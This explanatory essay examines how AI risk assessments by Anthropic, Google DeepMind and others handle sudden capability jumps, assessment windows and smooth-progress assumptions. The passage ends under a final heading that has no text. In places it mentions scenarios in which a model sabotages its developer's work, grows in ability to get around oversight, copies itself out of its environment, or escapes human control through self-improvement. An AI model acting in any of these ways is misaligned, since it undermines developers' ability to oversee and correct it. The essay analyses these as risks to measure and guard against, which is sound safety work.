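# How AI risk assessments treat sudden jumps in capability: time windows, smooth-progress assumptions and neglected scenarios

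## What a risk assessment's time window is, and what counts as a jump

An AI risk assessment is a judgement, usually published as a report, of how likely AI systems are to contribute to severe harm. Examples of such harm include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or sabotaging the work of the company that runs it. Developers such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assess their own systems, while governments assess the field more broadly. Assessors look at what the models can do, how they behave and what safeguards are in place. They then state a level of risk, sometimes as a number and often as a word such as "low".

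The conclusions of an AI risk assessment hold for a limited time, because the models keep improving. The assessment window is the period for which the authors intend their conclusions to hold. If they don't state it, readers have to infer it from dates and schedules. Many authors also assume that capabilities will not jump during the window. A short window combined with this assumption of smooth progress might leave out unlikely but very harmful futures. People who work on AI risk disagree about how much this matters.

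### Coverage dates, reassessment intervals and forecast periods

Each Anthropic report describes the company's models and safeguards as of a coverage date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires that date to be no more than 30 days before publication. The report covers every model publicly available on that date, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

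Anthropic used the whole allowance for its second report, which came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The report raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Strictly, the new rating describes the risk in mid-July. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while".

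A coverage date also determines which models a conclusion applies to. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and noted that its claims covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. They did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. The opening sentence of an earlier pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) similarly limits the argument to the company's "Summer 2025" models.

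Read literally, a coverage date implies nothing about the future. The reassessment interval, which is the time allowed between one assessment and the next, extends the conclusion past that date. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so at worst a reader relies on a description about seven months old. Anthropic must produce a separate analysis sooner if it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also do so within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models, though it may make that determination some time after internal use of the model began.

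Anthropic first set a three-month limit on the gap between evaluations, missed it by three days, and in October 2024 extended it to six months to avoid rushed testing. The older policy also mentioned a "6x scaling buffer". A safety buffer is the gap between the capability level that triggers a response and the level thought dangerous, and this one was measured in growth in scale rather than months. Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the buffer, and in practice the buffer relied on an assumption of smooth progress. Anthropic judged the danger minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale".

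Forecasts give much longer windows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan to prevent severe harm from AI that matches highly skilled people at most mental work. Shah and colleagues considered evidence about progress up to 2030. They thought they could make informed estimates of what drives progress only about five years ahead, and they found planning much further impractical in so fast a field. The 2030 limit applies to their evidence for one premise, that the current way of building AI will keep producing gains. They do not promise that their safeguards will hold until then, and they expect to revise the plan. Still, a forecast period includes systems that nobody has built yet, which a coverage date cannot do.

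### The other "time horizon"

Shah and colleagues call their five-year window a "future time horizon". The term is easy to confuse with another, unrelated use of "time horizon" in AI research.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, most of them in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success changes with the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

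This figure measures how difficult a task the model can handle. It does not measure how long a model can work unattended, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A user also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because, as METR (2026) pointed out, some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. "Task time horizon" is the safer name for METR's measure. An assessor might record a ten-hour task time horizon in a report with a six-month assessment window, and neither figure would limit the other.

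### What counts as a jump

A jump, or discontinuity, is a gain in capability far larger than the earlier trend implied. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a study of abrupt advances in the history of technology, measures a jump's size as the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the gain, minus the years that actually passed. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago after rising by two a year, and a new invention has now raised it to 800, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Because it took five years, the discontinuity is 95 years.

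AI Impacts recorded a jump as a discontinuity if it equalled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and as a large one if it equalled more than a hundred. If the earlier data were sparse or erratic, a point might seem surprising only because the trend was badly drawn, so the researchers used the label "robust" only for clear departures from an established trend. The method also does not count it as a discontinuity when a field stalls for a century and then makes up the lost ground all at once.

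AI Impacts' threshold of ten years' progress is sensible for the size of ships but far too coarse for AI. The METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the task time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On that trend, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a more than 100,000-fold increase. A model could arrive two years ahead of trend, making four six-month intervals' worth of progress at once, and still fall well short of the threshold. The window and the buffer are what matter to a risk assessor, because a much smaller jump is dangerous if it carries capability past the buffer before anyone tests again.

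Whether a change counts as a jump can also depend on whether capability is plotted against calendar time or against inputs, meaning the computing power, data and research effort that go into building a system. Suppose, for illustration, that capability rises one step each time inputs grow tenfold, and that this takes two years. An assessor who tests every six months sees a quarter of a step between tests. Now suppose AI systems take over much of the research, and inputs start to grow tenfold every two months. The slope stays the same when capability is plotted against inputs, but becomes twelve times steeper when it is plotted against time, and the same assessor now sees three steps between tests.

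DeepMind's assumption of "approximate continuity" applies to progress relative to inputs, not calendar time. Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps in general capability while inputs grow gradually, but they see a significant chance that automated research would produce a large jump in calendar time. The assumption therefore supports only reassessment schedules based on inputs. An assessor who tests every few months must assume that progress is smooth over time, which is a stronger assumption that DeepMind does not make.

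Assessors who rely on smooth progress have to name the axis in advance and be able to measure it. Almost any jump looks gradual against some quantity if people can search for that quantity afterwards, but a curve found that way would not have warned anyone.

### Fast progress without a jump

The online essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "discontinuous" only for a switch to a new mode of growth, visible as a sudden step in capability or in its rate of change. Progress along a single curve is merely fast, however steep the curve. Guns developed from the arquebus to the musket to the rifle through many small inventions, and the pace rose sharply during the industrial revolution without any single great leap. Nuclear weapons did arrive in a leap, because a fission chain reaction needs several breakthroughs in place together and an incomplete bomb is worth almost nothing. The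 essay argues that most technologies are more like guns, because if people can do a thing well after a year's work, they can usually do it slightly less well after 0.9 years.

Fast but continuous progress has a safety advantage over a sudden jump because weaker versions of a dangerous system exist first, and someone may notice them if they are testing at the time. An assessor who tests only twice a year can get the same two results from very rapid continuous progress as from a true jump.

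Even a modest acceleration can use up a buffer early, without any jump in capability. Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the acceleration. It defines doubling as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, and a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain. Over six months, the gain is threefold at the normal rate and ninefold at the doubled rate. A sixfold buffer measured in the same units would last six months at the normal rate but run out sooner at the doubled one. Assessors who assume smooth progress therefore still have to decide how fast it might be.

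### Splitting the risk in two

Once an assessor has fixed a window, an axis and a size that counts as a jump, every possible future falls into one of two groups. Either a jump occurs within the window or progress stays smooth. The probability of harm is then the sum of two terms:

P(harm) = P(harm | smooth) × P(smooth) + P(harm | jump) × P(jump)

The vertical bar means "given". P(harm | smooth) is the chance of harm if no jump occurs, and the formula multiplies it by the chance that no jump occurs. An assessment that conditions on smooth progress estimates only P(harm | smooth).

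Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a jump within the window is 5%, and that the chance of harm is 0.1% if progress stays smooth and 5% if there is a jump, perhaps because the safeguards were built for weaker models. Smooth progress then contributes 0.1% × 95%, or 0.095%, and a jump contributes 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, for a total risk of 0.345%. Assessors who condition on smooth progress would report 0.1%, less than a third of the total, because they omit the jump, which accounts for about 72% of the risk.

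The 0.1% figure is correct if no jump happens. How far it understates the total risk depends on the chance of a jump and the chance of harm if one happens, both of which are hard to estimate. With a 1% chance of a jump, the total falls to 0.149%, and the jump accounts for a third of it. The jump and no-jump cases contribute equally when the chance of a jump is just under 2%. If a jump raised the chance of harm only to 0.5%, it would account for about a fifth of the total, even at the original 5% chance of a jump. An assessor may therefore have good grounds for leaving the jump out if jumps are very rare or if the safeguards would still work after one.

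The chance of a jump also depends on the length of the window. If it were 5% in each year, independently of other years, it would be about 2.5% over six months and nearly 23% over five years. A short window legitimately reduces how much jumps add to the estimated risk, but the next assessment has to cover the remaining risk, and it has to happen in time.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the same algebra to the broader worry that an assessment's argument might be wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A is "the argument is sound", a published estimate is really P(X | A), and the full probability is P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A). For example, a report might put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance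 of happening if it does, the full probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure.

An assumed error rate of one in a thousand is not too pessimistic for expert work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because the designers' model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

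If an argument assumes smooth progress, a jump is one way it can fail. Anyone can foresee the possibility of a jump, unlike the hidden flaws that mostly concerned Ord and colleagues. They observe that no argument can fully account for its own failure, though it can account for the failure of one of its parts. The assumption of smooth progress is one such part.

They also answer an objection that applies here, which is that more uncertainty could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. In general it could, and a jump in AI's defensive abilities could conceivably make the world safer. But a starting estimate of 0.1% can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, while it can rise by far more. The correction matters much less for risks that already look high, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

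Assessors can't look up the chance of a jump. Some may still try to estimate it, while others may cover the danger without putting a number on it, for example through frequent retesting or wide safety buffers. Either approach can lead to a headline rating of "low", and so can leaving the jump out altogether. A reader therefore needs to know whether the assessors estimated the second term of the sum, covered it some other way, or dropped it.

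## The case for assuming roughly smooth progress

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in detail that a developer may plan around smooth progress. But if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think a major problem they had not foreseen would very likely arise. In effect they accept that a very large jump could carry a high chance of harm, so their case depends on such a jump being improbable, though they give no numerical estimate of its probability.

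### Five assumptions about how AI will develop

DeepMind's plan rests on five assumptions:

- Developers will keep making AI more capable in the current way, by scaling up computing power and data, relying on learning and search, and finding more efficient algorithms.
- AI will not stop improving when it matches the most capable people.
- Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, and it could plausibly come by 2030.
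- AI systems that automate research could set off a feedback loop and speed up progress drastically.
- General capabilities will not make large jumps relative to inputs. This is the assumption of approximate continuity.

Because powerful AI could arrive soon, Shah and colleagues favour "anytime" safety methods, which a developer can add to existing training at short notice, over theoretical work that might take many years. They don't expect AI's abilities to stop at human level, so they expect people to need AI's help in supervising AI. Because AI may also speed up its own development, they think it must eventually do much of the safety research too.

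Shah and colleagues support the first assumption with evidence that covers the period up to 2030, though they expect the current approach to last longer. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. They rely on a 2024 study of four things that might halt this growth: electric power, the supply of chips, the supply of data, and the minimum time that a training run's calculations take. The study found that none of the four was likely to prevent a run in 2030 with 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that someone would pay this, because wages make up more than half of the world's economic output, which gives companies an enormous incentive to automate work.

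The first assumption could fail in two ways. If the current approach stopped producing gains, much of DeepMind's research would lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also go away. If a new approach replaced the current one, the danger would remain and many of the plans would no longer apply.

### What the continuity assumption allows

The assumption of approximate continuity in DeepMind's paper excludes sudden jumps in capability and, according to a footnote, any drastic enough acceleration relative to inputs. It still allows small surprises and surprises in a single skill.

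If progress is roughly smooth, developers can learn by trial and error. A safety method that works on weak models and fails on strong ones should begin to fail on models only slightly stronger than today's, when failure still does little harm. The method also doesn't have to withstand an arbitrarily capable system. Shah and colleagues aim to cover capabilities that could plausibly arise over "the next several scales" and defer other problems, such as superintelligence and "goal drift", in which a model's aims change as it reasons and learns during use. In 2025 they judged that models learned too little during use for goal drift to be a near-term concern, and they recommended monitoring that ability in case this changed.

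If progress is roughly smooth, developers can use trends to anticipate dangerous capabilities. A developer that sees its models getting better at hacking can improve misuse detection before those skills become dangerous, and can strengthen the isolated environments in which models run before any model can copy itself out. This only works if the developer knows what its current models can do. Shah and colleagues value gradual release partly because users collectively tend to find abilities that the company missed. But users find them after release, when the company has already made its risk assessment.

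Automated research could still produce a jump in calendar time, but they argue that if AI also speeds up safety work, the jump will look closer to trend when measured against the amount of safety work done. Six months might contain several years' worth of safety research. In the near term they expect AI to accelerate capability and safety research at similar rates, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. They find the longer term hard to predict, and say that safety might need extra investment if automation speeds up capability research more. Even if both accelerate equally, safety also depends on institutions outside the laboratory, such as legislatures and hospital IT departments, which would still work at their usual pace.

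### How much surprise the plan can absorb

Shah and colleagues don't need perfect predictability. They can tolerate sudden improvements that are not too large, not too frequent and not too general.

The smooth-progress assumption requires that a model not go from completely incapable to reliably capable of a task in a single jump. A moderately large jump carries some risk, but the severe harms at issue require a model to carry out complex plans, which takes reliability. Take a plan with 20 steps, each of which must succeed. A model that manages each step half the time completes the plan about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. A jump from incapable to moderately reliable therefore leaves most long plans out of reach. The model's chances are higher, and this argument is weaker, if the model or the person using it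 can notice a failed step and try again, as a hacker often can.

A company can mount an emergency effort after an occasional unexpected jump in capability, but Shah and colleagues consider this too expensive and unsustainable as a general strategy.

Generality matters because real tasks draw on many abilities. A model that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws would still have to choose a target, get in unnoticed and make use of the access, and it would be held back if its other abilities had not improved. This reasoning works best for an AI acting alone. A skilled criminal who lacks only the ability to find flaws could use the model for that, do the rest himself and get the full benefit of the narrow jump.

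They set no numerical limits for any of these conditions. They come closest when discussing the evidence, saying that the most concerning risks would surprise them only if a model went from chance-level accuracy to above 90%. A rise from 30% to 80% would presumably be tolerable, though it could easily use up a thin safety buffer.

Developers need wider safety margins when improvements are less predictable. Suppose a developer expects its next model to score 40 on a test of dangerous skills and regards 60 as the danger point. If its forecasts are usually right to within 5 points, it can wait before adding protections. If they are often wrong by 25, it needs the protections now, even though the model will probably not require them. If progress were completely unpredictable, any new model might have any ability, so the developer would have to guard every one as if it were the most dangerous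 imaginable. Shah and colleagues consider adequate protection economically infeasible in that case.

Shah and colleagues don't estimate the cost. The argument explains why a developer needs progress to be continuous if it is to keep scaling up, but it has no bearing on whether jumps will happen. A developer that found its models unpredictable could also choose not to build the next one, an option Shah and colleagues don't weigh when they discuss margins.

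### The four supporting claims

Shah and colleagues support approximate continuity with four claims. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. Broad measures of AI ability have tended not to jump as developers scaled up. Performance on single tasks occasionally jumps, but almost never from chance level to above 90% in one round of scaling. Lastly, they think the specific stories about how a future jump might happen are unlikely.

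They support the first claim with a theoretical argument as well as AI Impacts' historical cases. When thousands of researchers and billions of dollars go into improving something, the work divides into many parallel streams, each tackling part of the problem. Some parts are complements, meaning that progress requires all of them, so solving one only exposes the next bottleneck. Other parts are substitutes, where a gain in any of them adds to the total. A lucky year in one stream then tends to coincide with ordinary years in the rest, so the total varies less than its parts. Researchers also take the easiest gains first, which makes a single transforming insight harder to find over time.

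The averaging of substitutes depends on how independent the streams are. Suppose there are N streams of equal size, that the yearly gain in each has variance σ², and that the correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of the average gain is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The average of 100 fully independent streams (ρ = 0) fluctuates only a tenth as much as a single stream, measured by standard deviation. If the streams have a correlation of 0.2, the average fluctuates 46% as much, and adding more streams can never bring that below about 45%. Shah and colleagues claim only that the streams are "at least partially decorrelated", which is reasonable but still allows for surprises that affect every stream together, such as a better training method that all of them can use.

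Of the ways a future jump could happen, they take threshold effects most seriously. Perhaps many abilities appear at once when reasoning becomes coherent enough. A partial precedent is that asking a model to reason step by step helps only once the model is large enough. They answer that average performance with this technique still improves smoothly with scale, and that other technologies also have thresholds but rarely jump. The second point relies again on the historical base rate, so the four claims are not fully independent. If AI is too different from earlier technologies such as ships and telegraphs, two of the claims both become weaker.

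In their summary, they add that very large jumps appear rare "particularly when measurements are taken at relatively close increments" of computing power, so developers who test only after a tenfold increase can't expect the same smoothness.

### What Shah and colleagues concede

A paradigm shift is the largest exception. A new way of building AI could bring new problems and a different rate of progress, and the historical base rate might not apply to it. Shah and colleagues say they would then have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. They think a shift is unlikely in the near future because the money, hardware and trained workforce are all geared towards current methods, and they know of no alternative that comes close to matching them. But they add that the reward for finding a cheaper alternative grows as training becomes more expensive, which could make a shift more likely.

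A jump could also come from within the current paradigm. A radically different training technique would probably improve smoothly along its own curve, but that curve might start well above the old one. They consider this unlikely but do not rule it out.

Some apparent jumps come from strict scoring. If a correct answer consists of ten symbols and a model's accuracy on each rises steadily from 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 11% to 60%. Scoring each symbol separately shows a gradual improvement. But Shah and colleagues also concede that researchers may find the smooth measure only after seeing the jump, which is a form of hindsight bias. People also usually care about the strict score, since half of a working program is not much use, and it may be impossible to predict that score from the smoother one. A smooth curve helps an assessor who was already tracking it and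 knew what level meant danger.

The most important concession for assessment windows concerns elicitation, the techniques people use to get the most out of a finished model, such as better instructions, added tools and cheap further training. Many studies of smooth scaling hold these techniques fixed, so they could miss jumps that come from improving them. Inside a company, staff decide when to introduce a new technique and can test it first. If outsiders discover one that works through ordinary access, users everywhere may suddenly gain abilities that have never passed a safety test. Shah and colleagues call this "potentially destabilizing". Reassessments triggered only by a new model or more computing power would not catch it, because neither the model nor its training has changed.

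They judge the evidence for approximate continuity "relatively robust" but urge caution because no theory rules out jumps. Their judgment seems fair for the general ability of successive models built in the same way and tested at close intervals. It is much less secure for a single dangerous skill, or for a model that millions of people already have when someone finds a better way to use it.

### Slow adoption as a separate ground

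Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give a reason for calm that does not depend on capabilities improving smoothly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite their importance. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption and spread of those products through the economy. They argue that each stage has its own limits on its speed, and they expect transformative effects to take decades.

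*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up published later that year, says that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Society therefore has many chances to intervene between a laboratory result and its effects, and needn't worry so much about the speed of development. On this view, a jump in capability in the laboratory need not bring a jump in risk. The guide adds that a breakthrough announced the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of its position.

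Their examples show how long the delay can be. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, hardly any ChatGPT users had taken them up. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. That rise weakens the argument from slow adoption, because it means a company with a huge user base can end a delay almost overnight by changing a default.

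Narayanan also argues that the outside world limits development itself. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), he and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discuss agents that book travel, which have to fail in real conditions in order to learn. That takes time, and customers may not want to be the test subjects. According to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Narayanan agreed that it would count against this thesis if models generalised well from games to open-ended tasks, or if simulations became convincing enough to replace real experience.

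Software engineering is one test of the theory. Narayanan noted that by September 2026, AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies. Companies were releasing software moderately faster, not enormously faster as some people had expected, and they still needed engineers, whom some had expected to become obsolete. The benefit to users remained unclear. This is good evidence that a large gain in capability can have a modest economic effect. It is weaker evidence about danger, because most of the obstacles were to doing useful work well, and an attacker doesn't need tidy code.

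### The argument in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that limit in 2026, in an exchange with the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, which asked whether AI is normal, Thompson accepted their account of the labour market but not their view of the risks. AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect, and he thought this could justify extraordinary government restrictions on what companies release.

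In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explained that slow adoption supports their argument about jobs but not their argument about misuse, because attackers don't have to reorganise a company before they can do harm. Their argument about misuse relies instead on the balance between attack and defence, and on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover. For example, automated tools have been finding software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and they became a core part of defence because defenders had them too. A would-be bioterrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical know-how, and governments can make each of these harder to get.

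Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition. They think AI might completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, as early internet worms did, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at risk. They estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restricting access gains little time. They also warn that if restriction were the main defence, a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could cause instability.

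Slow adoption can make a jump worse when the risk is misuse. A hospital has to find the money for new defences, install them and train its staff, while an attacker can start as soon as a model is available. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe the US government as poor at the coordination that resilience requires. A sudden gain in hacking ability might reach attackers within months and many defenders only years later.

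The delay also gives little protection against a misaligned model that its own developer uses for research, because the developer is the first adopter and may start using the model before anyone outside has heard of it. Here too Narayanan and Kapoor have a different argument. They say in their guide that people can keep AI under control even if its goals are wrong, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". An assessor who dismisses this risk because adoption is slow therefore reaches their conclusion without using their argument for it.

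They have also become more explicit about what could overturn their framework. The 2025 guide applied it even to AI that improves itself, because they thought the obstacles lay outside the technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) still made that argument but called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". Narayanan's example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In September Narayanan predicted that even complete automation of the tasks in most office jobs would bring no discontinuity, since people would still do the work that is hard to specify and could keep oversight that way. But Narayanan wrote that human control could break down in a fully closed loop of self-improvement, and that regulators would do better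 to target such loops than to limit computing power.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in November a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement to get early warning of its effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of social change.

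Some critics reject the framework altogether. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the original essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, and stresses how different AI may be from earlier technologies. The essay's popularity has no bearing on whether its argument is right. The second objection is stronger, because the case for slow adoption is inferred entirely from earlier technologies, none of which could do research or act on its own.

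Even if the inference is sound, it gives a risk assessor only part of what they need. Narayanan and Kapoor aim to describe the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They also say that, if wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". An assessor who gave their view a 90% chance of being right would still need a separate account of the other 10%.

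## The case for assessing current models and reassessing often

A developer that plans around smooth progress relies on the trend holding for as long as the plan runs. Some risk assessors would rather test existing models, state how dangerous they are now, and repeat the assessment before the results go out of date. Anthropic has moved a long way toward this approach. In 2023 it built a margin for future progress into its tests, and since 2026 it has published a description of its current models and safeguards every few months.

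### Why assess only what exists

People are poor at forecasting AI capabilities, and perhaps worse at forecasting which ones will be dangerous. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. It put Claude 2, its best model in September 2023, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3, which called for much stronger protections, if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later Anthropic decided that self-replication at that level did not need ASL-3 protections and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing.

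Anthropic's guess about timing was better. In its 2023 policy, it predicted that the ASL-3 rules might start to matter "in the next year or two", and it first applied them to a model in May 2025, 20 months later. Rough forecasts of timing can therefore be useful, but a developer gains little by preparing early for the wrong danger.

Claims about current models are also easier for outsiders to check than forecasts are. Reviewers can criticise the reasoning in a five-year forecast, but they have no model to test it on. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* challenged a claim about current models, finding that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

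Short intervals between assessments keep some forecasting errors small. Suppose an assessor doesn't know whether AI will improve at the usual rate or at twice that rate. The two possibilities differ by five years' worth of normal progress over five years, but by only six months' worth over six months. Testing twice as often therefore halves the buffer needed to cover this uncertainty.

More frequent testing shortens the time a sudden jump goes unnoticed, but it doesn't reduce the safety buffer needed to absorb the jump. If a new technique adds a year's worth of progress overnight, a buffer smaller than that fails whether the next test is three months away or six. If a jump is equally likely at any moment and tests happen only on a fixed schedule, the average delay before the next test is half the interval, so three months for a six-month interval and six weeks for a three-month one.

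Even a very short window therefore relies on a forecast. A developer that retests every six months assumes that nothing will go from safe to dangerous in less time, or that something will trigger an earlier test. This forecast is still much easier to make than one about 2030.

Frequent testing also lowers the quality of assessments, which is why Anthropic lengthened its original three-month interval. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to the online guide *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and nobody could produce a careful document of that size every few weeks.

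Assessing current models avoids the errors that come from forecasting, but it is still hard to measure what a model can do. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it found this increasingly hard to rule out with confidence, and its judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage.

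### From a buffer to a dated report

The 2023 policy tied testing to effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in how finished models are used. It wanted the tests to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that barely passed one test should therefore still be below that level by a factor of 1.5 after the fourfold increase that triggers the next.

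Anthropic later gave an example of a normal year in which effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the three-month limit would usually come first. The compute trigger mattered when a single large training run passed the fourfold mark partway through, or when progress became much faster. At three times the normal pace, effective compute would quadruple in about two and a half months, so the test would come before the three-month limit without a change to the schedule.

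A calendar interval can't adjust in this way. The compute-based schedule could handle a sudden jump in capability over calendar time, including one from automated research, as long as capability rose roughly in line with inputs. The factor of six would not help if capability jumped ahead of inputs.

The first policy also made a small allowance for better elicitation by counting a model as ASL-3 if further elicitation work, costing less than 1% of the model's training cost, could bring it to the dangerous level. Anthropic also committed to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them.

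In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger and applied it to performance on automated tests in risky domains. The other trigger became six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, measured in calendar time because Anthropic had no better way to estimate their effect. Anthropic also replaced the fixed sixfold buffer and the 1% rule with a more general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers and to estimate informally what further scaling and research would do.

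The new wording explicitly assumed smooth progress. Staff had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", which excluded sudden jumps from such enhancements. Anthropic said in a footnote that it allowed some headroom in case someone modified or stole a model in the months after testing, but that such future effects were very difficult to estimate.

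Under the 2024 policy, if staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it and strengthen the safeguards. This cautious default protects against uncertainty about the model being tested, but it offers less protection against an advance that comes after the model has passed.

Anthropic also stopped planning so far ahead for higher levels. In its 2023 policy, it had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped that general commitment in March 2025, two months before it first applied ASL-3 protections. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

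Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite that introduced the regular Risk Reports. Anthropic at first required each report to cover every model publicly available on the day of publication. In version 3.4, of July 2026, it introduced the coverage date so that staff would not have to incorporate late changes at short notice. It said it wanted the reports to be more thorough than the documents that accompany each new model, and to stay "applicable over several months". Anthropic therefore has an assessment window in mind, although its policy does not give an exact length.

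On 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

### How the current rules would handle a jump

The regular reporting schedule in version 3.4 is meant for periods without sudden jumps in capability. If a jump occurs between reports, how it occurs matters most.

A sudden jump in capability might come with a new public model. Capability determines whether a model gets a separate analysis at release, so a model that improved sharply with little extra computing power would get one.

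A sudden jump in capability might come with a model that Anthropic uses only internally. The 30-day limit protects less in this case because it starts when the company itself finds that the risk is greater, not when staff begin using the model. However, Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and in the next report it must discuss whether earlier decisions to use such models still look reasonable.

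The August 2026 report described one such internal model, Model 2. Axios reported that Anthropic was using it heavily for coding and data generation and had no plans to release it. According to thezvi, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. If the reporting rule had covered only public models, readers would have had no reason to expect those figures.

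Lastly, someone might find a much better way to use a model that is already public. The rules are weakest here because Anthropic has released nothing new, so the requirement for a separate analysis does not apply. Readers may have to wait for the next scheduled report, though Anthropic is free to publish sooner.

Each report must include a "looking forward" part on plans for monitoring and reducing risk, but it need not predict when new capabilities will appear. In that part of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic hoped to improve its assessments "to account for increased model subversion capabilities", meaning a growing ability to get around oversight. Anthropic evidently expected this ability to grow, but that part of the report gives no date or amount. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its case on misalignment that capabilities and propensities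 "might change suddenly with scale".

Anthropic does give dates for its safeguards. Its public Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records how they turned out. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways past the filters on biological and chemical weapons that would work at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic set a target of 1 January 2027, said it had moderate confidence, and finished on 6 October 2026. Dated goals help with planning, but without a matching estimate of when capabilities will arrive, readers can't tell whether January 2027 was early enough.

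A report's description of safeguards remains partly binding after the coverage date, because Anthropic commits to follow that description or to record and report important departures. It cannot make the same commitment about capabilities, which its own researchers are working to increase.

### What Anthropic gained and lost

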